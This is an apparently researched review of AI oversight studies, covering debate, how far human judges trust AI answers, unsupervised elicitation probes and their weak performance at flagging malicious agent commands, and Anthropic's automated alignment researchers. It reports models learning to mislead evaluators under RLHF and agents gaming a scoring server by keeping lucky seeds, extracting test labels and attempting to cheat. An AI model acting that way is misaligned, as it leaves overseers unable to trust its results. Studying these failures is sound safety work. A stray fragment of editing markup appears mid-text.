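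The protocol rejects some correct arguments. Suppose that a true conclusion depends on 1,000 independent true steps, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9 per cent. No single figure is wrong enough to contest, but together they give the conclusion a probability of $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, and the prover loses. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. The guarantee against dishonest provers does not need stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the restriction is reasonable for fuzzy judgments, since people should distrust an argument that depends on the exact values of many rough estimates.

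The result is mathematical and has not been tested experimentally. The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly. The proof assumes that a person judges the smallest parts correctly, which is in doubt on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. The protocol will also reject a safe model if the only arguments for its safety are unstable.

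### Overseers who are unsure, not wrong

The judges in the QuALITY debates had no opinion about the stories, but overseers of a real system will often have an opinion about what they are judging, and they may have picked it up from the system. The experiments in *Confirmation bias* study the case where the opinion comes from the system.

In the first, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each from contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they gave a first answer as a probability, questioned the language model GPT-3.5, and answered again. They could not look anything up. They knew the model was right most of the time. It was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model before the conversation,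 one for each answer. Telling half the participants about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect.

People's accuracy rose from 55 per cent to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting the model's answer every time. Those who read arguments for both answers ended at 73 per cent and the others at 69 per cent, a difference that was not significant. On average, the odds that people gave to the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. They were somewhat sensitive to the model's errors, but still tended to move towards its answer when it was wrong.

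Arguments for both sides weakened this pull. The gain in accuracy where the model was wrong comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs replication. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, perhaps because they doubted a model that was usually right.

In the second experiment, which gave people more help, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 such questions over several weeks. For each question, participants recorded a probability, read an answer by GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time, and recorded a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI and recorded a final probability. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. Participants with the list got 73 per cent right, and those without it got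 74 per cent.

When GPT-4's answer was wrong, people became more confident in it after doing their own research, even with the whole web available. The same thing happened in a second wave, in which participants earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people's confidence rose whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. For example, an answer might be right about five words of a Lojban sentence but wrong about the sixth, which decides the question, and each word that checks out makes the whole answer seem more reliable.

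Both experiments split the results by whether the model was wrong, not by whether the person's own first guess was wrong. In the first experiment those guesses were close to chance, so the beliefs it tested had mostly just come from the AI. The best evidence about convictions people already hold comes from research on debate.

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged claims before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent with debate and fell from 61 to 60 with consultancy. The sceptics began almost as accurate as the others, at about 60 per cent, so a person's general outlook was a poor guide to whether they were wrong about a given claim. Confidence in the first answer is a better guide. The table gives the percentage of first answers that changed.

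| Confidence in first answer | Wrong, then right: debate | Wrong, then right: consultancy | Right, then wrong: debate | Right, then wrong: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5 | 53.6 | 11.8 | 40.7 |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0 | 46.5 | 20.2 | 35.6 |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3 | 41.9 | 13.1 | 26.7 |

After a debate, people who had been unsure and wrong corrected themselves in 62 per cent of cases, and people who had been sure and wrong in 33 per cent. A test that used only unsure judges would measure only the higher rate. Debate was not significantly better than consultancy at correcting mistakes at any level of confidence. Its advantage came from talking fewer people out of right answers.

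Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related, more specific claim. Judges' accuracy went from 41 to 58 per cent with debate, and from 51 to 49 per cent in a separate group with consultancy. Because the consultancy group started ten points higher, the debate group finished about nine points ahead, which is less than the two changes suggest.

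This is evidence that debate can correct people who are wrong. But 58 per cent is far below the 84 to 88 per cent that judges reached on QuALITY, where they had no prior opinion and could read verified quotes. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to prior beliefs. In Carro and colleagues' sample, less confident judges gained about four points more than more confident ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The best human result in that study, 65 per cent, came from combining judges' votes, weighted by confidence. The sample balanced true and false beliefs, though, and a panel of overseers who share a false belief might gain nothing from voting.

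Model judges did worse. When the researchers wrote a false general belief into Claude Sonnet 4's instructions, debate lowered its accuracy from 13 to 8 per cent. With a true belief, debate raised it from 91 to 93 per cent. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate raised accuracy from 4 to 20 per cent when the belief was false. Models may treat a belief in a prompt more as an order than as a conviction, so these results are weak evidence about how stubbornly people hold their beliefs.

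### A model that already knows the answer

A question usually has an answer key because someone has worked out the answer, often in published text that language models train on. So the models in an experiment may be better informed than they would be on a target task. Knowing the answer lets debaters give the judge real reasons instead of only plausible ones.

Elasky and colleagues' experiment supports this. Debate helped in the pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and had no effect where the two were about equally good. The benefit also depended on the judge checking the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and took its disagreement as evidence in itself. There were only five pairings, and the three where debate helped involved the most capable models,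 so the critic's advantage may be a proxy for something more general. Still, if a critic knows no more than its judge about an unanswered question, we should expect almost no benefit from debate.

AI assistance has a related weakness in that people can benefit from a knowledgeable model without overseeing it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Anthropic's 2022 data and found that participants were less likely to answer MMLU exam questions correctly when they had more than one exchange with the model. This suggests a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest.

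Suppose that a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-answer questions and guesses the others, which gives 65 right on average. The model is right 75 per cent of the time on both groups. If the person answers the 30 and copies the model on the other 70, the expected score is

$$30 + 0.75 \times 70 = 82.5.$$

The pair does better than either the person or the model alone, even though nobody has examined an argument. This gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that their participants were unlikely to know, and on those subjects the assisted people did no better than the model. On a task where the model is usually wrong, copying its answers would do harm.

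### Becoming convincing without becoming correct

Most of these experiments used models that nobody had trained to persuade the judge. A developer who uses a protocol to produce training signals would be training the model to do that. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a model trained with an imperfect reward learned to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. These side effects shrank when the researchers rewarded it only for answers that matched the key or programs that passed every test. On the question-answering task, its explanations became unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

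The perfect reward exists only for checkable tasks, so a developer cannot use this fix on the tasks that most need it. The models date from 2024, but the difficulty comes from the reward. Later evidence on training with debate is mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, training debaters against a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics in one 2026 experiment, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, training with debate led to less reward hacking (earning high scores by gaming the scoring) than training on ordinary AI feedback.

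Style can sway a judge even without such training. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories, and presentation alone moved their verdicts by 8.6 points, whichever side was right.

### Conditions that count against a protocol

Experiments that hide the source text from the judge may understate how accurate real overseers would be and overstate how much debate adds. Judges are less accurate after a debate when they cannot look up the context of a quotation, whereas an overseer at an AI company could usually open the file. Judges without help can only guess, which makes the benefit of debate look large.

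Strict time limits probably make protocols look worse. In the first *Confirmation bias* experiment, people spent a median of seven minutes on a question and had no outside sources, which Recchia and colleagues think may have been too little. A safety assessment could take weeks. They also compared their freelancers with ten people who had web search but no AI answer. Those ten averaged 73 per cent, the same as everyone else, but two of them scored 90 and 88, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answer, and two others scored 50 and 58. Carefully chosen overseers might do much better than the average participant. Extra time may not improve accuracy, though, since the 20 minutes of research made people more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

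The quality of the help matters too. Experts judged that only about 40 per cent of GPT-4's research questions were likely to guide a non-expert well, and a better model might write better ones. The test's design may also have affected the result. In the first wave, people with the list scored 72 per cent and people without it scored 74 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. In the second wave, which rewarded correct answers and let people stop researching once they had a definite answer, the difference disappeared. The second wave was smaller, so chance may explain part of the change.

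Some test questions leave a protocol almost no room to improve accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments without injected beliefs, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was already right 93 per cent of the time before the debate. Debate raised its accuracy to 96 per cent, which was not a significant gain.

Keeping debates short may help debate more than it hurts it. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of about 100 words to hold people's attention. That leaves an honest debater very little room to explain a complicated truth to someone who believes the opposite, but it also leaves a dishonest debater too little room to build an argument of a thousand steps.

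## What happens to methods without trusted labels when the test data are less tidy?

text's source material, and the rewrite doesn't need one.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Few of the debate experiments kept a question fixed and changed one of its properties. Researchers have come closer to this with other methods that try to get correct answers out of a model on questions nobody can label reliably. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test data for these methods have three convenient properties that real data often lack. They built test data without those properties, and no method did reliably well on them.

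Some of the methods use easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training a model on easy questions with trusted labels and hoping it will do well on harder ones. The others use unsupervised elicitation, which relies on what the model has already learned instead of trusted labels. Both approaches had produced impressive results on ordinary benchmarks.

### Third-grade questions and college exams

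Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured easy-to-hard generalisation with a score similar to PGR, the supervision gap recovered:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{A_{\text{easy}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{hard}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

All three accuracies measure the same model on hard questions, after it has seen no examples, easy labelled examples or hard labelled examples. If the model gets 50 per cent right with no examples, 58 with easy ones and 60 with hard ones, SGR is 80 per cent.

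The team tested mostly Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on science, mathematics and trivia questions, and defined difficulty in several ways, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. SGR was usually between 70 and 100 per cent. When the team made 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard ones wrong, the model did better on hard questions after training on the easy ones. Training on easy examples helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. On college-level questions, SGR was 74 per cent with eighth-grade examples and 57 per cent with third-grade examples.

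Every hard question in the study by Hase and colleagues had a trusted label, because they needed one to score the model. They acknowledge that the results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can label accurately, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during their original training.

### Looking for the truth inside a model

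In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a pattern in a model's activations that tracks whether a text is true. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. In their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), the researchers first write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the method does not simply detect which word came last.

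They then train a linear probe, a small classifier that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the text is true. The probe never sees a correct answer. Instead, training minimises a loss with two parts. One part is large when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" don't add up to 1, and the other is large when the probe is not confident that one of them is false. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the two versions, the loss for one question is

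$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

For the question "Are cats mammals?", a probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. A probe that gives 0.5 to both is consistent but unsure, and its loss is 0.25. Probabilities of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero, but so do 0 and 1, so the loss can't be used to tell a probe that is always right from one that is always wrong. The researchers settled this by reporting whichever of the two readings of the probe scored better against the answer key.

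Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on correct labels got 83.7 per cent. The questions all had definite answers, and the team balanced the data so that each answer was correct equally often.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy both parts of the loss, whereas Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a text other than its truth would. For example, a probe can give the "Yes" version of a question probability 1 and the "No" version 0 if the question ends with the word "banana", and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them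 is always 0, so the loss is zero, although the probe is useless for answering questions.

The proof shows that such probes can exist but not that training finds them, so the team ran experiments. They took film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. In a substantial number of training runs, the probe instead identified the added word perfectly. Two other unsupervised methods also picked up the added word, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most.

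In a less artificial version, each review came with the opinion of a character called Alice, described in the prompt as an expert whose answers everyone copied. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, not the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer, without representing her opinion. With a different model that had been further trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically.

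One defence of CCS is that only a few features behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so a test for consistency alone can't distinguish it from the model's own knowledge.

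### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to answer this objection with internal coherence maximisation (ICM). The method starts by giving random labels to a few examples, then adds or revises labels one at a time. It mostly keeps changes that make each label easier for the model to predict from all the others. It also enforces simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

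Models trained on ICM's labels were 77 per cent accurate at judging solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 91 per cent accurate on TruthfulQA. Training on correct labels gave 78 and 92 per cent, while CCS reached only 67 and 63. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as a chat assistant. When another Anthropic model scored the answers, this assistant did as well on average as one trained with the company's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. This is the best evidence that methods without trusted labels can work outside tidy benchmarks, although the scores measure agreement with a model's preferences rather than accuracy.

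ICM can only find ideas that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues tested this with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at picking the preferred poem from a pair. That failure is harmless, since nobody expects a model to guess such an odd preference. It would be worse if a wrong idea were more prominent in the model than the truth.

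Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, then found that much simpler methods came close to ICM's results. One was bootstrapping, in which researchers ask the model to label some examples, put those examples and labels into the next prompt, and repeat. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, prompting with a single randomly labeled example worked almost as well as prompting with several correctly labeled ones. They concluded that matching small amounts of correct training data on these benchmarks "is not a very high bar".

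They also had trouble reproducing ICM, even with settings that its developers confirmed. On the chatbot preferences, its label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46. Some of the good results on TruthfulQA may also come from how the data are arranged. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and it comes with several answers that share the same correct label. The logical rule forces the model to give them all the same label, so if it recognises one as wrong, it labels the rest correctly too.

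Shrivastava and colleagues warned that all their results came from idealised conditions. True and false examples were about equally common, no prominent feature competed with the truth, and every example had an objective answer. In 2026, Canavan and several of the same researchers ran experiments without these conditions.

### When something else is more noticeable than the truth

Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping, CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, a family of open models from 2024, which had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning.

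To test whether a prominent feature distracts these methods, researchers gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and asked which was better. They then changed the prompts in one of three ways, each of which singled out one of the two solutions at random. In the first, a professor endorsed one solution, which tests sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people. In the second, one solution had extra punctuation, such as exclamation marks. In the third, one solution was written in the past or future tense.

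| Added feature | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's endorsement | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
| Changed tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The mathematics was the same in all three cases, so the added feature must explain the differences. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model (more prominent in what it represents) than punctuation or tense. They did not measure salience separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

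A professor's opinion is usually some evidence about the right answer, and the model could not have known that this professor was right only half the time. Following the professor was therefore a more reasonable mistake than following the exclamation marks, but it is the mistake that matters on hard-to-supervise tasks. For example, a model that judged claims about light in 1880 by what professors thought would have accepted the aether.

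Other tests used features that were already in the data. Each statement in LIAR, a collection of political statements, is labeled for factual correctness and for left or right leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method labeled most statements correctly. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth.

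The same happened with comments from news sites, where the researchers asked either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit. When they asked about sexual explicitness, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. The prompts stated clearly which question to answer, so clearer instructions alone may not solve the problem.

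### When almost every example is safe

A developer who wants to catch an AI agent running malicious code will have many examples of harmless code and few or perhaps no examples of attacks. This imbalance will probably harm CCS, because CCS subtracts the average activations from each example. Suppose a true text adds 1 to some activation and a false text subtracts 1. If half of the command sequences are malicious, the statement "Yes, this is suspicious" is true half the time, so the average contribution is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing.

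If 99 of 100 sequences are safe, the average is $(1 - 99)/100 = -0.98$. Subtracting it leaves the 99 safe examples at −0.02 and the single malicious one at 1.98, so only one example still clearly shows the difference between true and false. If all 100 are safe, every example ends up at 0, and the probe has no information about truth to learn from.

The team tested this on sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had typed into a computer, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. The training data were 50, 99 or 100 per cent safe. They scored each method by its AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the electrocardiogram study. It is the chance that the method gives a random safe sequence a higher score than a random malicious one. If two safe sequences score 9 and 5 and two malicious ones score 6 and 2, the safe sequence scores higher in three of the four possible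 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

When the training data were 99 or 100 per cent safe, no method exceeded 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 on the larger model. The probe had learned only from statements about numbers, so the shortage of malicious examples could not affect it. On the smaller model it reached only 0.67, whereas CCS reached 0.75 there with balanced data.

If one of 101 sequences is malicious, a method with an AUROC of 0.75 would on average rank 25 safe sequences as more suspicious than the malicious one, and a method with an AUROC of 0.87 would rank 13 that way. That might be good enough to decide which sequences a person checks first, but not to block commands automatically. A developer without labels also would not know which method had done better.

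Imbalance does not explain all of these poor scores, because unsupervised methods already did fairly badly on the commands when the training data were balanced. In their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers blame other prominent features, such as answer length. But the full paper reports that the safe and malicious sequences are of similar length, so length is probably not the main cause. A more likely cause may be that a weaker model had written at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. This difference is a side effect of how the researchers selected the sequences, and a method could learn it without recognising an attack.

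The theory also failed in one case. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K solutions and varied the share that were correct from none to all. The argument about averages implies that CCS and PCA should lose the information about truth at both extremes. They did much worse than on balanced data when every solution was correct, but as well or better when every solution was wrong. The researchers call this surprising and do not explain it. One possible reason is that wrong solutions vary in how wrong they are, so some information about correctness remains after the subtraction, whereas correct solutions are all equally correct. Unbalanced data therefore do not always hurt performance, and their effect is hard to predict from the method alone.

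### When some questions have no answer

The last convenient property is that every item has an answer the model could in principle give. Real data may include questions that are too hard for the model or have no determinate answer, and a good method should report uncertainty about them. To imitate such data, the team mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, such as the claim that the right to bear arms should be considered fundamental to personal liberty. The ideal method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and intermediate scores to political claims.

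They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from variation among the mathematics scores. If $V_M$ and $V_P$ are the variances of the mathematics and political scores and $d$ is the difference between their averages, their definition simplifies to

$$\frac{V_M}{V_M + V_P + d^2/2}.$$

Relative confidence is 100 per cent if the political claims all get the same middling score, and 50 per cent if a method spreads its scores equally widely around the same average on both kinds of question.

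Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60 per cent, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the mathematics and political scores have equal averages, a result below 60 per cent means that the political scores were at least four fifths as spread out as the mathematics ones. Bootstrapping came to mark all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS instead learned to separate mathematics from politics, which increases $d$. A low relative confidence can therefore mean that a method is overconfident about politics or that it is answering the wrong question. A probe trained with correct labels, and with a target of 0.5 for the political claims, did well, so the model's activations contained the information needed to tell the mathematical and political claims apart.

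These results matter particularly for fuzzy tasks. Every question on the usual benchmarks has an answer, so a high score is no evidence that a method can recognise a question without one. A safety assessment is likely to contain both kinds of question, and a reviewer who received equally confident answers to all of them would not know which to discount.

### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried combining the two approaches by training a probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on correct labels for the easy ones. They hoped to use the hard questions to find which features matter in the data and the easy labels to exclude those unrelated to truth.

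The other idea was to combine 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or the top PCA directions, since one of them might track the truth even if the most prominent one does not. One version weights the probes by consensus, reversing any probe that disagrees with the rest on more than half of the examples. This has the same weakness as a majority vote among reviewers, because if most of the probes respond to political leaning, the consensus will too.

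Another version weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy labelled questions, so that a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. This helps if the direction that tracks truth for simple statements about numbers also tracks it for the hard questions. Easy-to-hard generalisation relies on the same assumption.

The combined methods sometimes did better than the others, but not reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes were not misled by political leaning on the LIAR statements, but they still confused toxicity with sexual explicitness in the news comments. Cluster-Norm, a published method that adjusts the averages to remove distracting features, made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when a professor had endorsed one of the answers.

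### How far the results reach

The methods' scores may be slightly too high, because the team used labels for two choices that a developer would have to make without them. For each fully unsupervised probe, they chose whichever direction gave the higher AUROC, so none could score below 0.5. They also read the activations from the layer where CCS had done best on the unmodified mathematics problems.

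Other choices may make the methods look worse than they would be in practice. The models were small by 2026 standards and could not reason before answering. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture of school mathematics and political claims is unrealistic, and a method that learns to separate two very different kinds of text might not fail in the same way on a more uniform set of research questions. The command data are closer to what a developer would want to monitor, so the poor results there matter more. The team also suggests, but did not try, labeling the training data roughly with a weak classifier and using those labels to rebalance it. They warn that a prominent feature or questions without answers could mislead the classifier.

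The largest gap is that the experiments covered only prompting and probes, not fine-tuning the whole model or any weak-to-strong method. They replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which needs less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels on ordinary benchmarks. So the experiments don't directly test the method with the best earlier results. That method could be more robust, since fine-tuning may change which features are prominent in a model.

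*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats debate, bootstrapping and ICM as related ways of finding answers that are jointly likely according to the model. It argues that a pretrained model gives the tightest guarantee of any practical starting point, because training has made it the best available approximation to the data. But if the model has learned from text in which true claims and one side's political claims often appear together, labels that follow political leaning may be just as easy to predict from one another as labels that follow the truth. Running ICM on the LIAR statements, with a prompt that asks for factual correctness, would test whether this happens.

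## Do results on automatically graded tasks carry over to other work?

Canavan and colleagues tested existing methods on less tidy data. A method can also come to depend on tidy data earlier, while researchers are choosing between versions of it. An Anthropic study from April 2026 is a good place to look for this dependence, because AI agents developed the methods and could check their scores without limit.

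In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better methods of weak-to-strong training. They chose this problem because a computer can grade the outcome. The agents tried to raise a single number, performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the gap between the weak teacher and the ceiling that the student closes. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes the problem as "unusually well-suited to automation" and warns that most alignment problems are much less neat.

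### Five days of raising one number

The teacher and the student were small open models from the Qwen family. The teacher had about half a billion parameters and the student had about four billion. The team built three test sets, each with ordinary questions and some from a different or harder source.

| Test set | What the models judged | Ordinary test questions | Unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
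| Chat preferences | Which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems, 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | Whether a program is correct | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours between them at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its predictions to a server that returned the PGR. The team kept the test labels out of the workspaces.

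The agents had several times as many working hours as the two researchers, so the comparison somewhat favors them, but time alone probably doesn't explain a fourfold difference. Each agent also started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. This mildly supports the worry that copies of one model are less independent than the same number of people.

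### One of the methods, step by step

One of the discovered methods combines the teacher's labels with the student's predictions from before training. It had a PGR of 0.78, and the team later tried it on a production model.

1. The method asks the untrained student which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. It records how strongly the student leans each way and how much the answer varies.
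2. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on pairs like this one, based on the teacher's confidence, the student's leaning and whether the two agree. No correct labels are involved. The method looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's leaning with the teacher's label, which gives a new probability that each reply is the better one.
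4. It trains the student on these probabilities, re-estimates the teacher's reliability using the trained student's predictions, and updates the probabilities. It does this twice.

Suppose the untrained student gives reply A an 80 per cent chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. On pairs like this, the teacher picks B 60 per cent of the time when B is better and 40 per cent of the time when A is better. The new probability that A is better is

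$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73,$$

so the method overrules the teacher. If the student had given A only a 52 per cent chance, the result would be 0.42, and the teacher's label would stand. The method can therefore correct the teacher only where the student already has a fairly clear opinion. If that opinion is wrong, the method may replace a correct label with a false one.

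### Why mathematics and code stayed out of the search

Wen and colleagues let the agents search only on the chat preferences, although mathematics and code have more clear-cut answers. In those two tasks, the agents kept finding ways to score well without using the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge. In mathematics, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could choose that. In code, agents wrote and ran tests to see which programs worked. They also grouped the programs by the AI model that wrote them and worked out which groups contained more correct programs.

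Two of these shortcuts depend on the tasks having checkable answers. Choosing the most common answer works in mathematics because many attempts at a problem end in the same number, but it doesn't work for essays, which are rarely identical. Running a program shows whether it works, so an overseer doesn't have to judge it. A high PGR on these sets could therefore come from a property that most target tasks lack.

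Testing on unfamiliar questions did not expose the shortcuts. Those that worked on the ordinary mathematics and code questions also worked on the competition problems and the harder programs, presumably because both sets contained the same patterns. Questions from a new source expose a shortcut only if they lack the pattern it relies on.

Other tricks relied on the scoring server. Agents trained a model with many random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. They also extracted the labels of the five questions they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR went up. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was extreme, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

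None of the researchers had predicted these hacks. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that used them. But Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring effectively turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data that researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high even without cheating, because it is the best of many attempts.

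### From one dataset to the next

To test whether the methods worked elsewhere, the team applied two of the best to mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not add or remove parts of a method. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned result on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgments, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

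Crispness does not explain this pattern. The correctness of a program is as crisp as that of a mathematical solution, yet the top method recovered twice as much of the gap on mathematics as on coding. It did best on chat preferences, the least crisp task, where Burns and colleagues had found that weak-to-strong training recovered little. The most likely reason is that the agents developed the method on that dataset.

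The team also tried the method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about how helpful chat replies are. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report lists other methods with a higher PGR, so the trial did not test the strongest one.

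Wen and colleagues think the student's untrained opinions on the production data were too weak, like the 52 per cent in the example above, to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the student knew because they only asked it to choose A or B in a single word. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer opinions, but they did not try this.

The production trial also had an answer key, since the team scored the result on held-out data. The original search and the trial both used chat preferences but differed in model, data and training system. The trial therefore shows weak transfer from one graded dataset to another, and does not directly measure the effect of checkability. In the earlier formula, it concerns $E - C$, the difference between the tasks in an experiment and the checkable tasks that developers care about, not $C - N$.

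Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong methods that work across many domains could train models to evaluate fuzzier work, such as how well an agent plans a research project. Nobody could calculate PGR for such work, but success in many different graded domains would make the hope more reasonable. The results on code and on Sonnet 4 are reasons for caution.

### Ten problems that already had benchmarks

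The August 2026 follow-up *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) found much better transfer. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to avoid ten kinds of misbehavior, including deceiving users and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden.

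The agents were scored on the share of the gap to a perfect result that they closed on each benchmark, and these shares were combined using a geometric mean. This penalises uneven results, so a trick that works on only one benchmark adds little to the score. For example, a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third would have an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent.

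The top method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the team's automated audits. The gains did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also reports a trial closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for ways to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. Its best method closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic also had a model check about 1,600 transcripts from the main study for cheating, and it found attempts in 39.

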